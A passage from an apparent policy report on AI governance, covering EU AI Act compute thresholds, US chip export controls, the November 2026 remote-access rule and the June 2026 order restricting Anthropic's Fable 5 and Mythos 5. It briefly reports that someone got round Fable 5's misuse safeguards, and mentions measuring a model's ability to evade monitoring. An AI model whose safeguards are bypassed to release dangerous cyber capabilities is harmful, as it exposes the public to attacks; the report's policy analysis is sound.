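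The formula covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The Act counts cumulative compute, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model spent another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

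The CV vendor might also train its rented model further on old job applications. Under the Commission's guidelines, this would make the vendor a GPAI provider only if it used more than about a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a maker of hiring software would need.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It will usually know before training begins because developers allocate computing power in advance, a point the law firm Pinsent Masons takes from the Act's recitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can argue with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines require that argument to rest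 on the model's capabilities, so good safeguards or harmless customers would not be enough. The argument could plausibly succeed for a model that was built with outdated methods and performs far below the leading models despite using a lot of compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

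### Whether compute tracks danger

The best-known case against such thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere For AI. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that governments had chosen their thresholds with little scientific support. Small models kept overtaking much larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the formula above, and within a year Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth of that compute.

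*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) set out the usual reply two months before Hooker's paper appeared. It treats compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, leaving later tests to judge how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act mostly uses compute this way, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concedes more, describing capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a "very imperfect" one, unsuited to deciding by itself whether a risk is acceptable.

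The training-compute threshold is a filter, so if it catches a large but harmless model, the developer only has to do some testing and paperwork. The filter is harder to defend when it misses a dangerous model. *Beyond Training* lists four ways, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model while staying under the threshold. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model it already has, or let the finished model do more computation on each question. The computation used in the last method, called inference-time compute, does not count toward a threshold based on training.

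Hooker's concern has become more pressing since 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that he disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

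A threshold of 10^26 therefore misses most of the year's models from one of the world's leading developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used that figure as its main reporting threshold, and California's SB 53 still uses it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and covers many more of these models. Some Claude models may have fallen below it, since Kaplan wrote that many used "considerably less" than 10^26, but a record-setting model probably did not. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models. In replies to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov takes it to be consistent with more than 10^26 for the largest, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0.

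The EU's advantage may not last long. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold every year, possibly tenfold or more. Suppose a leading model of 2026 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the requirement falls fivefold a year, a developer could match that model in late 2027 with 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold, and with less after that.

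The biggest developers keep using more training compute. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest estimate for any model and 94 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold roughly every 19 months. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one of very few models above the EU's threshold when negotiators agreed on it in late 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A current count for either threshold would be unreliable because Epoch AI has no compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest and most capable. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, but that list would cover only the EU market and the EU's threshold.

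These trends support moving the threshold in opposite directions. If the tier is for the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the Commission should raise the threshold, because models from 2024 that exceed it are now far behind the leading models. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. If the aim is to catch dangerous abilities, the threshold should fall as those abilities take less compute to produce. The second aim better fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to public health and security, and it matches the dangers listed in the Code.

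The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on GPAI models, covering compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025). But the Omnibus did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026.

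### Other ways to draw the line

One proposal is to adjust compute counts for better algorithms, a measure called "effective compute" that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses. But nobody knows the rate of improvement well enough. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a threshold set at 10^25 in 2024 would be equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. At a tenfold rate it would be equivalent to 10^23, which is the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, so every GPAI model would be in the top tier.

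Another option is to test capabilities directly, for example by measuring how much a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack. The Act already allows this, since a model can qualify through "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" whatever its compute. Tests measure danger more directly than FLOP counts do, and they can detect gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining measures miss. In an example Radar Digital takes from Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

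Tests take more work than calculating training compute, which only requires multiplying three numbers, and they can't be run until the model exists. A careless tester may also miss some of what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises the questions of whether the Act requires evaluations of all GPAI models and how the AI Office would divide its scarce resources among them. If the office can't test every model, it needs a simple way to choose which ones to test, and Heim and Koessler propose using compute for this.

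OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use pretraining loss to set limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. He would combine measures of a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it does, and would have independent evaluators inside the company. Both men were discussing voluntary limits on progress, but the same measures could help the Commission decide which models belong in the systemic-risk tier.

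The last alternative is to regulate large developers instead of large models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The rule could apply to companies based on their annual spending on AI research and development. A company cannot avoid such a rule by splitting its compute between training and inference, and the rule can also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally. The AI Act covers these models poorly because its definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue over $500 million.

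A rule based on size works best while only rich companies can build dangerous models. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling several-fold a year, much of the cost will fall too, and a small company could eventually build a model as dangerous as today's largest. That model would be below both compute and spending thresholds. The Commission could still designate it as having systemic risk under the AI Act, but only if someone had tested it.

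## How US export controls reach chips and computing power

The AI Act allows a company to train a model of any size on whatever chips it can get. US export controls limit which chips some companies can buy and, since November 2026, how many they can rent. They don't require anyone to test or document a model. An exporter needs the government's permission to send a controlled chip to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses.

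### From the statute to the licence

The legal basis for US export controls on chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president power over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It replaced a 1979 law that had lapsed, after which presidents had kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The 2018 Act mostly lets the executive decide which goods to control, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, does this through the Export Administration Regulations.

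BIS can rewrite these regulations quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to issue its latest chip rule without prior notice or public comment. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. By comparison, the AI Act took more than three years from first draft to entry into force.

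A company that wants to export a chip first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a five-character code. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips are in 4A090. The entries describe what an item can do, so a chip's classification doesn't depend on its name or the buyer's intended use.

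The company then looks up the destination. BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns, such as national security (D:1) and missile technology (D:4). Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Exporting advanced AI chips to a country in any of these three groups generally requires a licence. D:4 includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which is why the US government can limit how many chips the Gulf states buy. Germany is in none of these groups, so a German company can normally buy the same chips without a licence.

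To get a licence, the exporter tells BIS what it is sending, to whom and for what purpose. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. For each type of application, the regulations set a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. Licences often come with conditions, such as a limit on the quantity or a ban on resale.

A shipment that normally needs no licence for its destination may still need one because of the recipient or the purpose. BIS's Entity List names companies and institutions to which some or all US goods can't be sent without a licence. Its end-use controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" that an item will serve a particular purpose, such as developing missiles. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the control by not asking an obvious question.

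### Chips that never enter the United States

Nvidia designs its H100 chip in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a server containing it can go from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. The US uses the foreign direct product rule to control such shipments. Under this rule, even a foreign-made item with no American parts is subject to US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.

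The version for advanced chips has two tests, one for the product and one for how it was made. An H100 meets the first because its performance puts it in entry 3A090, and the second because TSMC makes it with American machines from designs created with American software. Every leading chip factory depends on such tools, so the rule covers practically all advanced AI chips, including any that a European company might design and have made in Taiwan.

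US law also applies to foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent of their value. This *de minimis* test differs from the direct product rule, which depends on the tools used to make a product.

BIS has kept extending its reach. In December 2024, it brought more foreign-made items under its regulations and added entries for chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The direct product rule for advanced chips now applies worldwide. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this scope in November 2026 while abolishing the rest of the Biden-era rule that introduced it.

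### Total processing performance

The main test in entry 3A090 is a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Because speed is multiplied by bit length, a manufacturer can't change a chip's score much by quoting its speed at another precision. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia's data sheets often give, which assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation.

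A chip is in the top category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test catches small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A lower category, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips.

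| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 |

The H20's score is 32 points below the lower category's main threshold. Nvidia designed it for China with that threshold in mind.

### How the limits have moved since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that reached a processing performance score of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which measures processing performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed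 the H20. BIS describes the 2023 rules as reinforcing limits on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished language model. To produce each token, the processor must read the model's weights from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, at roughly 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350, so it was poor for training but quite good for answering users' questions. Companies can therefore work around a TPP limit much as they can a training-compute threshold.

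The Biden administration's last major attempt to control chip exports was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for favoured buyers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips with few limits. Most other countries would each have been limited to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though trusted companies would have had ways to obtain more. Countries under arms embargoes would still have been barred. The rule also included a control on model weights.

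Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US partners. The text stayed in the regulations, so for eighteen months exporters had to work out which parts still mattered, including passages that only repeated older guidance. BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

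The terms for China changed more often. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent share. The 2018 Act forbids the government to charge for licence applications, and in January 2026 the government instead imposed an import tariff on chips that pass through the US to other countries.

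In a rule issued the same month, BIS said it would consider applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, meets both limits, but the newer B200 meets neither. The rule also required an independent laboratory in the US to test the chips, and it limited exports to China to half the volume the exporter sold to American customers.

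The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who could buy older American chips would stay dependent on them and have less reason to buy from Huawei. That policy is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the original justification for the threshold, that chips far weaker than the H200 were too useful to China's military. The government's share of the revenue makes it even harder to see the limit as a measure of danger.

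The US still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and even older ones need a licence that BIS can refuse or stop issuing. The licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad, so a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore needs one too.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until this autumn the controls had a large gap, because BIS did not treat supplying computing power through the cloud as an export. It took this position in a 2009 opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, and the customer sends in data and gets results back. A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could therefore rent ten thousand of them in Malaysia,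 if their owner had acquired them lawfully.

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS did not draft the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI, which a recent executive order renamed for official purposes.

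The rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports on them, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor needs one.

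The other main part is an end-use control, and it applies in every country. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Significant means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

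That is 95 servers of eight chips each. For the newer B200, the limit is 333 chips, because the rule caps total performance, not the number of chips.

If the 760 H100s ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is fairly typical for training, they would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would need about a century to match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The limit therefore leaves Chinese customers enough computing power to adapt existing models or run them for many users, but far less than the largest training runs require.

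A data centre operator could try to stay under the limit by splitting its chips between buildings, so the rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls joined by fast cable would presumably count together. Whether a cloud company's sites in Frankfurt and Dublin would is less clear, since most large providers routinely move work and data between sites. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and raise the method of aggregation in their comments.

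In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. The difference would matter to a data centre with two unrelated Chinese customers that each rent 400 H100s, because the customers are over the limit together but each is far below it.

The control also applies to changes of use after the sale. Suppose a German cloud company buys 1,000 H100s for German customers, without needing a licence. Two years later it wants to rent them all to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. No chip moves, but US export law has long treated a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", which can need a licence as a shipment can. The German company would have to apply to Washington, as would anyone who had bought the chips from it second-hand. Similarly, under the AI Act, the supermarket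 takes on a provider's duties when it turns an office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants.

BIS could regulate cloud computing without declaring it an export because the control still applies to the chip. Renting out the chip's computing power is now one of the purposes that can require a licence. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it.

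The *de minimis* test does not exempt a covered American chip that a foreign manufacturer has built into a server. The chip remains under control, however small its share of the server's value.

| Case | Licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian cloud company imports 1,000 H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| A US cloud company imports them to Malaysia for Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must report |
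| The US company plans to rent all 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the end use |
| A German data centre provides 500 H100s to Chinese customers and no more | No, as the total is about 7.9 million TPP |
| A German data centre provides 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No, because of an exemption |
| A Chinese company builds a data centre in Texas and uses it from Shanghai | No, because nobody exports the chips |

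The fifth case exempts "commercial recommender systems" like those that online retailers and social media companies use. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model as easily as they can rank products, so the exemption depends on the data centre's operator knowing what its customer is computing as well as how much.

This is a building-block rule, but whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer is headquartered, how much computing power is involved and, for recommender systems, how the system will be used. BIS mostly considers who will benefit from the computation, so a Chinese hospital training a model to find tumours would face the same limit as a developer of military software. Officials will review licence applications case by case and could take the hospital's purpose into account.

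The rule extends controls to data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if they serve those countries' companies. The embargoed countries themselves were already under control, though press coverage such as Johnson's describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres there.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual for a regulation and may reflect a weak legal position, since many of these data centres bought their chips lawfully and relied on BIS's own opinions about cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements significant but contestable. BIS doesn't have to prove those claims to block a company's next shipment of chips.

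Suppliers are being more cautious than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told specialised cloud companies they will not supply them if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule would let those companies rent out about 760 H100s without a licence. A seller that refuses to supply anyone with Chinese customers does not need to work out which data centres are linked, so the most careful companies may in practice treat the threshold as zero.

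The rule also affects chip factories. A factory may not know whether the chip it is making will end up in a data centre, and a customer might misdescribe the design. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit. The November rule removes some of these exceptions for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, so a start-up in Singapore may now find it harder to have even an ordinary processor made in Taiwan.

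### The Dutch controls

European states also regulate building blocks for security reasons, and the Netherlands has the most important one, ASML's lithography machines. ASML has never delivered an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed the export. The older deep-ultraviolet machines can also make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send the better deep-ultraviolet models outside the EU. The government extended the requirement to two older models in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

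The Dutch export controls are in a ministerial regulation based on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state, for reasons of public security, control goods that aren't on the EU's common list. Like the American control list, the Dutch rule describes machines by their technical performance. It doesn't mention China, and officials judge each license application separately.

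The US had pressed the Dutch government for years to restrict exports, and from late 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over the two older ASML models because they contained some American parts. The Dutch government regained control of those licensing decisions in 2024 by requiring its own licence for both models. The US exempts the Netherlands and Japan from its foreign direct product rule for chip-making equipment because both have comparable controls. The AI Act plays no part in these export controls. A Dutch company can therefore be subject to the EU's rules on uses when it buys software to screen job applicants, and to national security controls when it sells a chip-making machine.

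### Bills before Congress

The Texas case in the table remains possible because the chips are not exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*, an analysis published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 December, that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS's rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but a sale from a warehouse in California to a site in Texas is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

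The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this more directly by amending the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access. It would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis, since BIS would no longer have to treat a rental agreement as a transfer of chips. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

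One Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, making it harder for a president alone to arrange another reversal like the one over the H20. Another would have Commerce track chips after export to check that they stay where the licence allows. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the US could use the direct product rule to claim control over their chipmaking machines itself, which would undo the arrangement under which the Dutch government now issues the licences.

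Nanos and colleagues list both the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act as upcoming legislation. Neither has much time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again.

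## When an AI model itself is controlled

Limits on chips affect AI models only indirectly, by making them harder to train and run. The US government has also tried to control the models themselves. It has written a rule on sending copies of a model's weights abroad, restricted who may use a model that stays on its developer's servers, and asked developers to let officials examine new models before release. Suppose the vendor of the supermarket's CV tool were in Toronto and used an American model. A control on weights would determine whether the vendor could have its own copy. A control on access would determine whether it could send CVs to the developer's servers, and a control on release would determine when anyone could use the next version.

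### Copies of the weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Control List as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer would have needed a licence to export such weights to any country. BIS would have reviewed every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

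The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives its reasons for controlling AI models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model's design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but its weights come from a long and expensive training run, so anyone who copies them gets most of what the developer paid for. BIS expected advanced models to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It saw some risk of theft even in allied countries, but thought American developers might have to store models there and elsewhere abroad to serve foreign customers well.

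The rule therefore included an exception, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies from a short list of favoured countries could have stored weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if the data centre met strict security conditions. One condition was that if an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, secured connection. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so the condition would have applied to interfaces with speeds of about 51 kilobytes a second or more.

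BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights made abroad if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips. A Brazilian developer that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed permission from BIS to send the weights to Argentina.

The entry did not cover weights that anyone could freely obtain, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after its developer has published it. A developer that failed to get a licence for one data centre in Brazil could still lawfully have published the same weights for the whole world, including China. In practice, the rule relied on the leading developers' commercial interest in keeping their best models'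 weights private.

BIS never enforced 4E091, because Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster reports that the formal repeal in November 2026 removed 4E091, which left the control list with no entry for model weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Five months before that removal, Commerce restricted two AI models by other means. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

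Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Commerce kept the letter confidential, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

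The government was concerned that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which might give foreigners access to dangerous cyber capabilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported the problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out. According to Sacks, the weakness was serious, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

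Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and that other public models could produce the same results. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. According to Anthropic, later tests confirmed that several less capable models, including competitors', could match what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

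Outsiders will find it hard to judge between these accounts. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that officials settled the matter behind closed doors and left no public written record. The Pentagon was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March it had labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. If so, the order did little to keep those abilities from foreign attackers, whatever officials' motives were.

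Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, in a second letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, and to their foreign employees and its own. The company described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security weaknesses, help with standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government.

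Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which by the company's own figures blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. The company says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. That assessment is awkward for the government because the old safeguards had prompted the order.

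The public probably got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic announced on 30 June that access would return the next day and confirmed on 1 July that it had. Rasser instead gives 30 June and counts 18 days without the model. Mythos 5 returned in stages, beginning with the approved US organisations.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce imposed the requirement so quickly by using an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had earlier used this method to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But a letter can only apply powers that BIS already has, so the order was lawful only if the export regulations cover the models, a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export, and the provisions Commerce cited extend to every foreigner.

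The regulations cover "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit this category best. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce may have been treating the whole model as controlled technology, which it had never done before. Mayer Brown also says that Commerce did not identify the item that the models were supposedly required for. The definition does contain the word "models", but it has since at least 1996.

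Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another possible defence, that the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. Anthropic would find this awkward to combine with its best argument, that users only ever receive answers, because that argument implies the company has not put the software itself into circulation.

It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. Commerce's letter covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. The second part relies on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens a file of weights in Anthropic's San Francisco office, the rule probably applies,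 assuming the weights are controlled.

An ordinary user never sees the weights. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question sends text to a server and receives text back. When a Canadian visitor to Chicago does the same, nothing has to cross a border, so Commerce would have to show that the answer "releases" the model's technology. Harvard Law Review calls that argument a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology, because the technology stays hidden.

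BIS's older opinions on cloud services also exempt remote use of software if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Even the AI Diffusion Rule specified that its conditions for approved data centres abroad did not prohibit giving customers access to AI models over the internet. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency already has.

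The government's most likely reply concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Commerce might argue that access is equivalent to release if enough answers let a Chinese laboratory reproduce much of what Fable 5 can do. This argument would be uncomfortable for Anthropic, which has often accused Chinese developers of distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can, with difficulty, partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use by likely competitors than for stopping a Canadian from asking one question.

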